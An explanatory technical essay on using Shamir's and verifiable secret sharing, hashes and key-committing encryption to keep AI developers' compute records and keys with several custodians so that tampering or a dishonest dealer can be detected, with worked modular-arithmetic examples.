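# Verifiable secret sharing for detecting a dishonest custodian of AI compute records and keys

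## Compute records, their custodians and secret sharing

Secret sharing is a cryptographic method for splitting a secret into parts so that a large enough group of holders can recover it and a smaller group learns nothing. Adi Shamir published the best-known version in 1979. Verifiable secret sharing (VSS), introduced in 1985, adds data or messages that let the holders check that their parts are consistent. Engineers mostly use both techniques to protect cryptographic keys. They could also protect the logs in which an AI developer records how much computing its training runs used, if governments and auditors come to depend on those logs but don't trust any one party to keep them.

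Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply VSS to records of AI computing. Searches of the web, preprints and news up to early December 2026 found none. The arrangement is therefore hypothetical, but all its parts have been published. The log formats come from work on AI governance, and the sharing schemes come from four decades of cryptography.

### What a compute record contains

A compute record is a log entry stating how much computing a workload used, on which chips, when and for what. Companies already keep such logs for their own purposes. To let outsiders rely on them, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) proposes that frontier AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing between AI research, safety research and customers, and that third-party auditors check the reports. Lifland wants the disclosures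 as a step toward "pacing", which means deliberately delaying when AI systems reach a given level of capability.

A week later Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out what the companies would have to log. Each would keep a database covering all the computing it uses, measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). Every entry would give the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The remaining fields depend on the kind of work:

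| Workload | Who is responsible | Further fields |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets; the jobs and AI agents it started; the agent that started it, if any |
| Serving customers | Customer's access key or login | Model; amount of text processed; transcript, unless the customer's terms rule out keeping one; whether the output feeds into training |
| Models in use inside the company | Access key | The same as for customers, plus any research jobs launched |
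| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model; amount of text processed; transcript under a similar condition; the workloads under watch |

A rival would learn a good deal from one entry in their illustration, which records a research job under the user name "mchen". The job took 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for a day, and the entry names the training script and the dataset.

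Under the proposal, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, sorts workloads by whether they advance AI capabilities, estimates how much of its hardware sat idle, and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In the sample disclosure, 64% of computing goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. The company would also publish an account of its method, an estimate of the error rate, and descriptions of about 30 randomly drawn projects from outside capabilities research. The auditor would work from the database that supports these disclosures, which the public would never see.

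A company under a limit would have a motive to tamper with that evidence. In the post announcing the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities computing starting in January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI rapidly improves itself. A company that must go from 64% to 15% can move its chips to other work, or it can relabel entries, which costs almost nothing. Lifland describes two general ways to defeat any such rule: persuading the auditors of a false allocation, or doing the forbidden work on chips they cannot see. Better custody of the records can help only against a false allocation, and only when someone changes an entry after it is recorded.

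That is still useful, because questions about a training run may come up long after it ends. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, count attribution and forensics after an incident among the main uses of compute records. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the size and speed of a developer's computing resources among the claims outsiders might want to check, and suggests that an internationally accepted way of checking could create a common, trusted source of information. A log serves neither purpose if its owner can secretly change it before those questions come up.

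### Why no single party makes a good keeper

Leaving the records with the developer is the cheapest option, but also the one outsiders have most reason to reject. Heim and colleagues warn that self-reporting by AI companies may become unreliable as the incentives to obscure results grow. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a design for verifying rules on large training runs, models the developer as a "covert adversary" that may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Such a developer could edit its own log to hide a violation. Dean and Larsen write that the remaining risks of their scheme include deception by executives and conspiracies inside a company that its leaders don't know about. In the second case, the board itself would benefit from keeping the records where the conspirators could not reach them.

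Handing everything to one outsider has the opposite defect, because it exposes confidential information. The entries name code, datasets and staff, and some include customers' conversations. Shavit expects that developers would refuse to reveal their training data, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training settings. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), any scheme for verifying workloads has to protect user data and intellectual property, and some schemes could give a regulator far-reaching powers to monitor and control AI chips. A thief could also steal a complete copy from a single office.

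Each obvious candidate for record keeper has a weakness. Heim and colleagues favour cloud providers because they already collect much of the data for billing and can work out how much computing a customer used. But some AI companies run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a provider, so the record keeper may be the developer itself or its close partner. A national regulator would satisfy its own government but alarm others. This matters most between the United States and China. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could give each side more confidence that the other is keeping shared safety commitments.

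Finally, auditors work for the company that hires them. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have each agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledge is voluntary and concerns model safety. It sets no deadline for the auditors to finish and gives them no duty to preserve compute records.

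### Hashes and commitments

Hashing is a standard solution to part of the problem. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. The common hash function SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Suppose the developer gives an outsider the hash of the "mchen" entry on the day the job ends, and later produces a version with 9,600 GPU-hours in place of 96,000. The outsider can hash the new version and see that the two hashes differ.

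Hashes can also protect the order and completeness of a log. In a hash chain each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

h(i) = H(record(i), h(i−1))

where H is the hash function. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents may do, uses this construction for its audit log, in which altering a past record invalidates the entries after it. An outsider who holds only the latest hash can thus detect a change anywhere earlier in the chain, or the removal of an entry from the middle.

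A bare hash has one leak. Suppose an outsider knows everything in an entry except the number of GPU-hours, and knows that this is a whole number below a million. The outsider can hash all million versions in about a second and see which one matches. The remedy is to mix in a long random number r, which the developer keeps secret, and publish

C = H(r, record).

The published value C is a commitment, which fixes a value without showing it. A commitment should be "hiding", so that C does not reveal the record, and "binding", so that the developer cannot later find a different record and a different r that give the same C. To open the commitment, the developer hands over r and the record, and anyone can redo the calculation. The developer would post C on a public board, where everyone sees the same commitments and nobody can withdraw them. Without such a board, a developer could show one commitment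 to the auditor and another to the regulator.

Most published designs for verifying AI computing give the inspector fingerprints of the data and leave the data itself with the developer. In Shavit's design, the chips take occasional snapshots of the model weights in their memory. The inspector gets the hash of each snapshot, and the developer stores the snapshot and the history of the training run that produced it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping the cables between a data centre and the outside world and hashing everything that passes. The inspector receives only the hashes, and may later challenge the developer to send the matching data to a secure facility. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's site, likewise separates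 capturing evidence from evaluating it, and relies on random samples from records the developer has already committed to.

Sampling keeps the burden small. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random challenges hit at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, regardless of the total number of records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that this probability is 96% for p = 0.1% and k = 3,200.

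A hash cannot restore the data it was computed from. In the tap design, the developer has to store everything that was hashed for as long as the agreement requires. If it deletes a file, the inspector has a 256-bit hash but nothing to check it against. Shavit proposes treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do. Whether this is enough depends on the penalties. If the penalty for a missing record is as severe as the penalty for the worst violation it could have contained, the developer gains nothing by deleting it, and hashes with one set of files would be simpler than any of the schemes described below. If regulators excuse losses caused by a failed disk, a ransomware attack or a bankruptcy, a developer with something to hide can easily delete its files and claim such a loss, while an innocent developer that did lose its files cannot clear itself. Secret sharing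 is of interest in this second case because it would keep a recoverable copy out of the developer's reach without letting any one outsider read it.

### Five custodians

Suppose five custodians each hold one share of the secret. Custodian 1 is the cloud provider whose chips run the training, custodians 2 and 3 are regulators from two different countries, custodian 4 is the auditor, and custodian 5 is an international body. The dealer, which creates the shares and hands them out, is the developer or a device in its data centre. The threshold is 3 of 5, meaning that any three custodians can recover the secret together, but any two learn nothing about it from their shares.

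With a threshold of k out of n, the secret survives the loss of n − k shares and stays hidden from k − 1 custodians who pool theirs. A three-of-five threshold therefore tolerates two lost shares or two colluding custodians. If the cloud provider and the auditor side with the developer and refuse to help, the two regulators and the international body can still recover the secret. The two regulators cannot read a developer's files without a third custodian's share. A threshold of two would let them do so, while a threshold of five would let any one custodian permanently block recovery.

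The closest published proposals to this arrangement use a threshold of that last kind, but to control permission to train rather than records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Jia et al., 2026) surveys proposals under which a large training run can start only once every required party has signed it cryptographically. No prototype exists, and the survey lists what should happen when a signatory does not respond as an open question. A vendor's white paper is closer in technique but is weak evidence. It describes PRIVATE.ME's *TrainingGuard*, a product that splits AI training datasets among independent custodians by secret sharing. The product covers the data used to train a model but not the computation.

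An arrangement with five custodians and a dealer can go wrong in more ways than a filing cabinet can:

- A custodian alters its share, and hands in a false one when the others try to recover the secret.
- A custodian loses its share, through a failed disk or because the organisation closes.
- A custodian still has its share and withholds it.
- A custodian leaks its share to another custodian, or to a thief who is collecting them.
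- The dealer hands out shares that do not fit together, so that different groups of three recover different secrets, or nonsense.
- The record was false from the start. The developer logged 9,600 GPU-hours for a job that took 96,000, and then split the false entry with perfect care.

An outside observer cannot distinguish loss from refusal, or some of the other faults from one another. When three custodians recover nonsense, one of them may have supplied a false share, or the dealer may have cheated all of them at the outset, and each party can blame another. A scheme meant to expose a dishonest custodian has to distinguish these cases, or an honest custodian may take the blame for a dealer's fraud.

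### Shamir's scheme

Shamir's method relies on the fact that k points fix a polynomial of degree k − 1. For example, two points fix a straight line and three fix a parabola. With only k − 1 points, the curve could still cross the vertical axis at any height.

To share a secret s with threshold k, the dealer picks a prime number p larger than s, draws random coefficients a(1) to a(k−1), and forms the polynomial

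f(x) = s + a(1)x + a(2)x² + … + a(k−1)x^(k−1) (mod p).

The notation "mod p" means taking the remainder after division by p. Custodian i receives f(i), and the secret is f(0), which no custodian receives. The dealer then destroys the coefficients, because anyone who has them and a single share can work out the secret.

A small case shows all the steps. Let the secret be 7 and the prime 11, and let the random coefficients come out as 3 and 4. (A computer stores any record or key as a number, so 7 can stand for either. Which of them is worth splitting depends largely on the size of the logs.) The polynomial is f(x) = 7 + 3x + 4x², and the shares are:

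| Custodian | 7 + 3x + 4x² | Share (remainder after dividing by 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, cloud provider | 14 | 3 |
| 2, first regulator | 29 | 7 |
| 3, second regulator | 52 | 8 |
| 4, auditor | 83 | 6 |
| 5, international body | 122 | 1 |

The first regulator's share happens to equal the secret. This does no harm, because the regulator has no means of knowing it.

Now custodians 1, 2 and 3 want the secret back. They could solve for the whole polynomial, but they need only its value at zero, and a method called Lagrange interpolation gives this directly as a weighted sum of their shares. The weight for custodian i is the product of j/(j − i) over the other custodians j who take part:

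- custodian 1: 2/(2 − 1) × 3/(3 − 1) = 3
- custodian 2: 1/(1 − 2) × 3/(3 − 2) = −3
- custodian 3: 1/(1 − 3) × 2/(2 − 3) = 1

So the secret is 3 × 3 − 3 × 7 + 1 × 8 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The weights depend only on who takes part, not on their shares, so anyone can work them out in advance.

If the first regulator and the auditor are unavailable, custodians 1, 3 and 5 can recover the same answer using the weights 15/8, −5/4 and 3/8. Dividing by a number modulo 11 means multiplying by its inverse, the number that gives a product with remainder 1. The inverse of 8 is 7, because 8 × 7 = 56 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11. The three weights become 6, 7 and 10, and 6 × 3 + 7 × 8 + 10 × 1 = 84, which again leaves remainder 7.

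Two custodians learn nothing about the secret by pooling their shares. If the cloud provider and the first regulator pool shares of 3 and 7, the weights above tell them that the secret is 3 × 3 − 3 × 7 plus custodian 3's share, or one less than that share, modulo 11. If custodian 3 holds 8, the secret is 7, and if custodian 3 holds 1, the secret is 0. Each of the eleven possible secrets matches exactly one possible third share, and since the dealer drew the coefficients at random, all eleven are as likely as they were before. More computing power would not help the pair. A hash's protection, however, rests on the assumption that nobody finds a way to break the function.

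With a prime of 11, a random guess at the secret has a one in eleven chance of being right. Real systems use primes of around 256 bits, which make a correct guess practically impossible, and a computer can still do the arithmetic in a tiny fraction of a second.

The plain scheme tolerates two custodians who lose or withhold their shares, and two who leak them, but it doesn't detect false shares. If the first regulator hands in 9 instead of 7, custodians 1, 2 and 3 recover 1, which looks as valid as any other secret. The scheme doesn't detect a dishonest dealer either. If the dealer had given the auditor 9 instead of 6, custodians 1, 2 and 3 would recover 7, while custodians 1, 2 and 4 would recover 8. Until they recovered the secret, all five would have believed that they held valid shares of the same record.

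Benny Chor, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Baruch Awerbuch introduced verifiable secret sharing in 1985 to deal with such cheating. Under a verifiable scheme, the custodians either catch a cheating dealer when the shares go out or can be confident from then on that their shares determine a single secret. The honest custodians can then recover that secret whatever the dishonest ones do, as long as not too many custodians are dishonest.

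## What to split: whole records, fingerprints or keys

A hash is enough to detect a changed record, so verifiable secret sharing is worth using only when the custodians must be unable to read the secret individually but able to recover it together without the developer. If the custodians may read the records, each can keep a copy. Otherwise, the data can be split in several ways, and the choice depends heavily on how much data there is.

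### Petabytes or megabytes

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a rough estimate for a very detailed log. They propose fitting each AI chip with a small trusted processor, inside a tamper-evident enclosure, that checks what the chip computes. A chip might run ten kernels a second (a kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices), and a kilobyte is enough to describe each one. That makes 10 KB a second per chip and 1 GB a second for 100,000 chips. Over a 90-day training run the log grows to

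1 GB/s × 86,400 s/day × 90 days ≈ 7.8 million GB, or 7.8 petabytes (PB).

Training repeats the same operations, so the log would probably compress well. Compression would shrink all the storage figures below in proportion, except those for keys and hashes.

Petrie and Aarne also describe a far smaller record, which suits a rule on the total computation used to produce a model. Each trusted processor keeps a table with one row for every chip that could have influenced its data. A row holds a 16-byte identifier and a 12-byte count of the arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that the chip has performed. A chip that sends data to another sends its table too, and the receiver keeps the higher count for each row. The separate rows prevent double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and passes it back. With a single running total,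 the first chip would add the 3,000 it receives to its own 2,000 and record 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations.

A table for a million sources takes about 30 MB, less than a hundred-millionth of the detailed log, but an investigator can use it to answer only one question. They would need the log to find out, a year later, which operations a suspicious job performed and in what order.

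### Sharing every byte

The most direct layout applies Shamir's scheme to the log itself. The dealer cuts the log into blocks of about 32 bytes, treats each block as a number and gives it its own polynomial. A share of a block is as long as the block, so each of the five custodians stores 7.8 PB, for a total of 39 PB. Better engineering cannot avoid this, because shares must be at least as long as the secret if a group too small to reconstruct it is to learn nothing, however much computing power the group has. Krawczyk recalls the proof in *Secret Sharing Made Short* (1993).

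Storing 39 PB would take about 2,000 hard disks of 20 TB each, a modest purchase for the owner of 100,000 AI chips. Sending and generating the shares would be harder. The dealer would have to send each custodian 1 GB every second for three months. With a threshold of three, the dealer would also need two random coefficients per block, or about 16 PB of random numbers, and a verifiable scheme would have to cover about 240 trillion polynomials.

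In practice, a dealer would stretch a short random key into the 16 PB with a pseudorandom generator and encrypt the shares on their way to the custodians. Krawczyk points out that either step reduces perfect secrecy to computational secrecy, which lasts only as long as nobody breaks the cipher or the generator. The developer would then be using petabytes of data for a perfect secrecy scheme without getting perfect secrecy.

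The 30 MB tally is small enough that the custodians could secret-share it directly. Its five shares would take 150 MB in total, and about a million polynomials would cover the whole table.

### Dispersing coded fragments

Michael Rabin's information dispersal, from *Efficient Dispersal of Information for Security, Load Balancing, and Fault Tolerance* (1989), can restore data from any k of n pieces but does not keep the data secret. Krawczyk outlines a version that uses the same kind of polynomial as Shamir's scheme but fills every coefficient with data. Shamir's dealer puts the secret in the first coefficient and random numbers in the others.

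Suppose the record consists of the three numbers 7, 3 and 4. As in the earlier example, the polynomial is 7 + 3x + 4x² modulo 11, and the five custodians receive 3, 7, 8, 6 and 1. Any three of them can solve for all three coefficients, which now hold three numbers of data instead of one, so each fragment needs to be only a third as long as the record. Five fragments of the log take 5/3 × 7.8 = 13 PB, or 2.6 PB per custodian. Three complete copies would also protect against the loss of any two, but would take 23 PB.

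The fragments leak information. The cloud provider's 3 is the sum of the three numbers modulo 11, so if the provider knows that the last two are 3 and 4, it can work out that the first is 7. A cloud provider can easily make such guesses about compute records because it knows which chips ran and when. Krawczyk notes that plain dispersal also assumes that every custodian returns its fragment unmodified. Publishing a hash of each fragment would expose alterations, but preventing the leak requires encryption.

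### Encrypting the record and sharing the key

Krawczyk's own scheme combines dispersal with encryption and Shamir's method. The dealer

1. draws a random key and encrypts the record with it;
2. disperses the encrypted record, or ciphertext, into five fragments, any three of which restore it;
3. splits the key into five Shamir shares, also with a threshold of three;
4. sends each custodian one fragment and, over a private channel, one share of the key.

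Any three custodians can rebuild the ciphertext, recover the key and decrypt. In Krawczyk's example, which also uses five servers and a threshold of three, the stored data take up 66% more space than the original database, against 400% more with ordinary sharing. The 90-day log would take up 13 PB in total with this method and 39 PB with ordinary sharing. Each custodian would also store a 32-byte share of the 256-bit key. The custodians could instead each keep a full copy of the ciphertext. The total would again be 39 PB, but any one surviving copy would be enough to recover the ciphertext.

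Krawczyk's method produces shorter shares than Shamir's scheme only for large secrets. *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing* (2025) gives an example with a 512-symbol secret, a 128-symbol key and a threshold of two out of three. Each share has 384 symbols, compared with 512 under Shamir's scheme. If the secret is the same length as the key or shorter, Krawczyk's shares are longer than Shamir's.

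Encrypting the whole log under one key would be a mistake because, as Krawczyk warns, revealing a key exposes everything encrypted under it. Custodians investigating one afternoon's work could then read the entire quarter's records. The log has to be divided anyway, because AES-GCM, a standard choice of cipher, can encrypt at most about 69 GB (2^36 bytes) in one operation (Kampanakis, Halevi and colleagues, *Blockcipher-Based Key Commitment for Nonce-Derived Schemes*, 2025). The log therefore needs about 113,000 segments, one every 69 seconds. If each segment has its own key, a custodian's key shares come to 3.6 MB.

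The ciphertext must be stored where the developer cannot delete it, because the key shares are useless without it. But *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires that confidential data never leave the monitored data centre, even in encrypted form, which rules out storing the ciphertext elsewhere. Rival states may well insist on this, because a ciphertext stored abroad remains at risk for as long as someone might collect three key shares or break the cipher.

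Petrie and Aarne mention storing logs locally and exporting them only after an incident, like an aircraft's black box. A sealed store in the data centre could hold the ciphertext while the custodians outside held the key. This arrangement would satisfy the rule against export, but protection against deletion would depend on seals and guards, and a fire could still destroy the only copy.

### Publishing hashes and sharing nothing

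Most published designs for verifying AI computing use the cheapest layout, in which the developer keeps the records and hands out only their hashes in advance. These designs take some care to stop the developer from omitting entries. In one version of Shavit's scheme, the chip signs the hash of each memory snapshot and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts, and the chip cannot resume work until the server acknowledges receipt.

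An append-only log, which lets the developer add entries but not remove them, usually organises the hashes in a Merkle tree. The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains. Changing any entry would change the root. To prove that a segment belongs to the log, the developer supplies the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. For 113,000 segments, that means 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. *A system overview* suggests that the monitoring devices could sign the roots, which would stop the developer from dropping commitments before they reach the inspector. In that design, a developer fails the challenge outright if it cannot produce a matching record.

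The table compares the layouts for the 90-day log, with five custodians and a threshold of three.

| Layout | Each custodian holds | Total outside the developer | Can one custodian read the records? | Can three recover them without the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir shares of every byte | 7.8 PB | 39 PB | No | Yes |
| Unencrypted fragments | 2.6 PB | 13 PB | In part | Yes |
| Encrypted copies, shared keys | 7.8 PB and 3.6 MB of key shares | 39 PB | No | Yes |
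| Encrypted fragments, shared keys | 2.6 PB and 3.6 MB of key shares | 13 PB | No | Yes |
| Hashes only | 3.6 MB of public hashes | 18 MB | No | No |

If the custodians need both secrecy and recovery for a log of this size, encrypted fragments with shared keys are the obvious choice. The custodians need VSS as well only if they distrust the dealer. Krawczyk also describes a "robust" version of the scheme, in which the dealer signs every fragment and key share so that the others can recognise an altered one. In *Robust Computational Secret Sharing and a Unified Account of Classical Secret-Sharing Goals*, Bellare and Rogaway (2007) analysed a variant that uses hashes instead of signatures. They found that it can fail if the cipher has only the security property Krawczyk specified, but that practical ciphers also have the second property it needs. Their analysis assumes an honest dealer, and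 they state that it does not cover VSS.

In the arrangement with five custodians, the dealer is the developer or a device in the developer's building, so we should not assume the dealer is honest. Krawczyk left verifiable sharing with short shares as an open question.

### The gap between the key and the record

Applying VSS to the key assures the custodians that their shares determine a single key, but not that this key decrypts the stored ciphertext. A dishonest developer could encrypt the log under one key and share another, or share the right key but hand over random bytes as the ciphertext. In both cases the shares would pass every check, and the custodians would discover the fraud only when they tried to decrypt, perhaps years later.

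A ciphertext can also decrypt to different texts under different keys. For example, a toy cipher might encrypt a record by adding the key modulo 11. The record 7 with the key 9 then gives the ciphertext 5, because 7 + 9 = 16. Decrypting 5 with the key 9 gives 7 again, but decrypting it with the key 4 gives 1.

Real ciphers attach a check value, called an authentication tag, that should reveal tampering by outsiders who don't know the key. The tag doesn't necessarily tie a ciphertext to one key, and *On Committing Authenticated-Encryption* (Chan and Rogaway, 2022) calls the belief that it does "a natural misconception". A dealer who knows two keys can construct a ciphertext that passes the check under both, which in AES-GCM takes little more than solving a linear equation. *How to Abuse and Fix Authenticated Encryption Without Key Commitment* (Albertini, Duong and colleagues, 2022) covers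 the same weakness in AES-GCM and in ChaCha20-Poly1305, another common cipher.

A dishonest developer might use the trick to pass an inspection. When the auditor asks to inspect a segment soon after the handover, the developer supplies a key that decrypts the stored ciphertext to a faithful log. The custodians' shares determine a different key, which decrypts the same ciphertext to something useless. Both decryptions pass the cipher's own test, so the auditor learns nothing from the inspection about what the custodians could recover.

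In AES-GCM, though, once the developer has picked the two keys, each character it chooses for one text fixes the corresponding character of the other, which usually comes out as gibberish. The developer therefore could not write two complete and plausible logs. It could still alternate readable passages with filler if the log's format allows filler, so a strict format in which every byte must make sense is a useful precaution.

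This problem has occurred in working storage software. In December 2025, Amazon Web Services reported in *Key Commitment Issues in S3 Encryption Clients* that six of its encryption libraries were vulnerable when they kept the encrypted data key in a separate file, because an attacker could replace that key with a new one. A custodian who holds a key apart from the ciphertext has much the same opportunity to replace it.

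### What the remedies cost

Key-committing encryption makes it infeasible to find a second key that opens the same ciphertext. Kampanakis and colleagues do this by adding a 32-byte value that depends on the key. On an Intel server, encrypting a 32-byte message takes 0.30 microseconds with their method and 0.09 with plain AES-GCM, but a 1 MB message takes about 90 microseconds with either. Chan and Rogaway replace the authentication tag with a hash of the original tag, the key and the cipher's other short inputs. The extra work does not grow with the length of the message, and the new tag commits to the plaintext as well as the key.

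Either method would add almost no overhead for 69 GB segments, but it only works if the software enforces the check. In April 2026, AWS disclosed a flaw (*CVE-2026-6550*) in another of its encryption libraries that let a local attacker bypass the key-commitment rule, so one ciphertext could again decrypt to several texts.

The custodians may still hold the wrong key, and they would not find out until they used it. A published hash of the plaintext has the same limitation but catches more. Before encrypting a segment, the developer posts a commitment to its contents on the public board, which takes another 32 bytes. After decrypting the segment, the custodians can check the text against the commitment, whatever cipher the developer used. The random number that stops outsiders from guessing the contents should go inside the encrypted segment, so that the custodians can do the check without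 the developer.

The developer should also post a hash of the ciphertext, so that no custodian can swap it undetected. If a key recovered from verified shares then doesn't decrypt the right ciphertext to the promised text, the custodians have lost the record and the fault lies on the dealer's side, though it may be accidental. *A system overview* points out that a failed hash check doesn't reveal whether the cause was evasion, a flipped bit or faulty software, and recommends that the parties agree beforehand on a procedure for finding out.

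Only a proof at the handover rules out this loss for every segment. Tas, Seres and colleagues (2024) introduced a suitable kind, "verifiable encryption under committed key", for selling files online. Before the buyer pays, the seller proves that the ciphertext contains data matching a published commitment and that a key fixed in advance will decrypt it. Here, the developer would act as the seller and the custodians as the buyer. *Fair Data Exchange at Near-Plaintext Efficiency* (2025) describes the protocol's proof as the same size for any size of file.

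Producing the proof takes the most computation. Kim, Kim and Oh (2026) cut the sender's computation for a 2 MiB file from 179.6 seconds to 2.75 seconds. If the time grows in proportion to the data, a proof for the 30 MB tally would take about 40 seconds. Proofs for the detailed log would keep about 1,300 machines of the same speed running continuously, which is conceivable alongside 100,000 AI chips but hard to justify for a log that nobody may ever open. A designer would also have to make the proof and the VSS scheme refer to the same committed key.

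Trial recoveries are more practical for the detailed log. After the dealer has handed everything over, the custodians pick segments at random, recover their keys, decrypt them and compare the results with the published commitments. This sacrifices some confidentiality, because everyone who takes part can read the chosen segments. Three hundred trials would expose about 21 TB, or 0.3% of the log, and the developer might agree to this only inside a secure facility.

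A developer would have to spoil 1.1% of the segments to make one full day out of the 90 unrecoverable, and 300 trials would have a 96% chance of hitting at least one spoiled segment. If the developer spoiled only one hour, the chance would fall to 13%.

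## Checking shares when they are handed out

With VSS, each custodian checks its share on the day it arrives. The check takes about a millisecond, and the other custodians learn nothing from it. Unlike a trial recovery, it doesn't require opening anything.

Block (2026), in *CS 594*, a university course on advanced cryptography, calls the guarantee of a single recoverable secret "strong commitment". It doesn't guarantee that the secret is a true record or a working key.

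The 1985 scheme was too slow to use because communication grew exponentially with the number of dishonest custodians it could withstand. It also required the dealer and custodians to exchange messages back and forth. Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, gave the first version in which only the dealer sends messages and each custodian checks its share alone.

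### Feldman's check

The check relies on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. It uses two primes p and q, where q divides p − 1, and a number g whose powers modulo p first repeat after exactly q steps. Anyone can compute g^x from x, but finding x from g^x is the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody can solve with today's computers in a well-chosen group of about 2^256 elements. The shares are numbers modulo q, so the prime 11, called p in the earlier example, is called q here.

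The dealer draws a polynomial as in Shamir's scheme,

f(x) = a(0) + a(1)x + … + a(k−1)x^(k−1) (mod q),

where a(0) is the secret s. It sends each custodian i the share s(i) = f(i) over a private channel. It also posts k commitments on the public board, one for each coefficient:

C(j) = g^a(j) (mod p).

Custodian i accepts its share if

g^s(i) = C(0) × C(1)^i × C(2)^(i²) × … × C(k−1)^(i^(k−1)) (mod p).

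Multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, so the right-hand side is g raised to a(0) + a(1)i + a(2)i² + …, which is g^f(i). The custodian can therefore compute g^f(i) without seeing the coefficients of the dealer's polynomial f.

For the five custodians, let p = 23, q = 11 and g = 2. The powers of 2 modulo 23 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat. The polynomial was 7 + 3x + 4x², so the dealer posts 2^7 = 13, 2^3 = 8 and 2^4 = 16. Custodian 2, the first regulator, holds the share 7 and computes

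- left-hand side: 2^7 = 13
- right-hand side: 13 × 8² × 16⁴ = 13 × 18 × 9 = 13.

The share passes. If someone had changed it to 9 on the way, the left-hand side would be 2^9 = 6, and the share would fail.

In plain Shamir sharing, a dealer could give the auditor 9 instead of 6 and nobody would notice until recovery. Here the auditor computes 2⁹ = 6 for the left-hand side and 13 × 8⁴ × 16^16 = 18 for the right, both modulo 23, and rejects the share because they differ. Even unlimited computing power would not help this dealer, because the eleven powers of 2 are all different and so 6 is the only share that gives 18. Three commitments also define a polynomial of degree two at most, so any three custodians with accepted shares will recover the same secret.

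The check adds little data. Three 32-byte commitments for each of the 113,000 segment keys in the 90-day log take up about 11 MB on the public board.

### How a compute total leaks

The first commitment is C(0) = g^s, so anyone who guesses the secret can check whether the guess is right. Guessing is infeasible if the secret is a random 256-bit key. But if the developer shares a compute total directly, and outsiders know that it is a whole number of GPU-hours below one billion, they could find it by testing every possibility, or much faster with a standard square-root search.

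The attacker writes the unknown total as s = m × u + v, where m is 31,623, just above the square root of a billion, and u and v are both smaller than m. Then

C(0) × g^(−m×u) = g^v.

The attacker first tabulates g^v for every v from 0 to 31,622. It then multiplies C(0) by g^(−m) repeatedly until the result appears in the table. The number of multiplications is u, and the matching entry's position in the table is v. Each half takes at most about 32,000 steps, so a laptop finishes in under a second.

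The same method works on the small example with m = 4. The table holds 1, 2, 4 and 8, and g^(−4) is 13, because 16 × 13 leaves remainder 1. The commitment, 13, is not in the table. Multiplying it once by g^(−4) gives 13 × 13, which leaves remainder 8, and 8 is in the table as 2^3. So u = 1, v = 3, and the secret is 4 + 3 = 7.

The 30 MB tally of operations per chip would also be at risk. Each row combines a count with a chip identifier, which the cloud provider may well know. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second reaches a count of about 8 × 10^21 in 90 days. The search would take about the square root of that many steps, or 9 × 10^10, which one well-equipped server could complete. The same search for a random 256-bit key would take about 2^128 steps.

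Feldman's original scheme avoids this problem by drawing a large random exponent x and hiding the secret in a few of its leading bits. Anyone who could guess those bits from g^x better than by chance could also compute discrete logarithms. With a 1,000-bit prime, a size described as reasonable in the paper, each polynomial hides about ten bits of secret. A total below a billion takes 30 bits, so it would need three polynomials.

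The version in Block's lectures is simpler and puts the whole secret s in the exponent, which reveals g^s. Chen and Lindell, in *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*, acknowledge that people often consider this leak a "flaw", but point out that it does no harm when s is a private key and g^s is its public key. The random keys that encrypt log segments have no public counterpart, but Feldman's scheme can protect them too. As a precaution, the developer should hash s to get the encryption key, because the discrete logarithm assumption rules out finding all of s but does not rule out learning partial information about it.

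### Pedersen's second polynomial

To share a small number directly, the dealer can mix randomness into the commitments, just as it mixes a random number into a hash. Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, does this with a second polynomial,

u(x) = b(0) + b(1)x + … + b(k−1)x^(k−1) (mod q),

whose coefficients are all random. The scheme also needs a second base h, a power of g whose exponent nobody knows. The dealer posts

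C(j) = g^a(j) × h^b(j) (mod p)

and sends custodian i two numbers, s(i) = f(i) and u(i). The custodian checks that g^s(i) × h^u(i) equals the same product of commitments as before.

Let h = 3 and u(x) = 5 + 2x + 9x². The commitments become 2^7 × 3^5 = 8, 2^3 × 3^2 = 3 and 2^4 × 3^9 = 12. The first regulator receives 7 as before, together with u(2) = 45, which is 1 modulo 11. The left-hand side of its check is 2^7 × 3^1 = 16, and the right-hand side is 8 × 3² × 12⁴ = 16. If the share were altered to 9, the left-hand side would be 18 and the check would fail.

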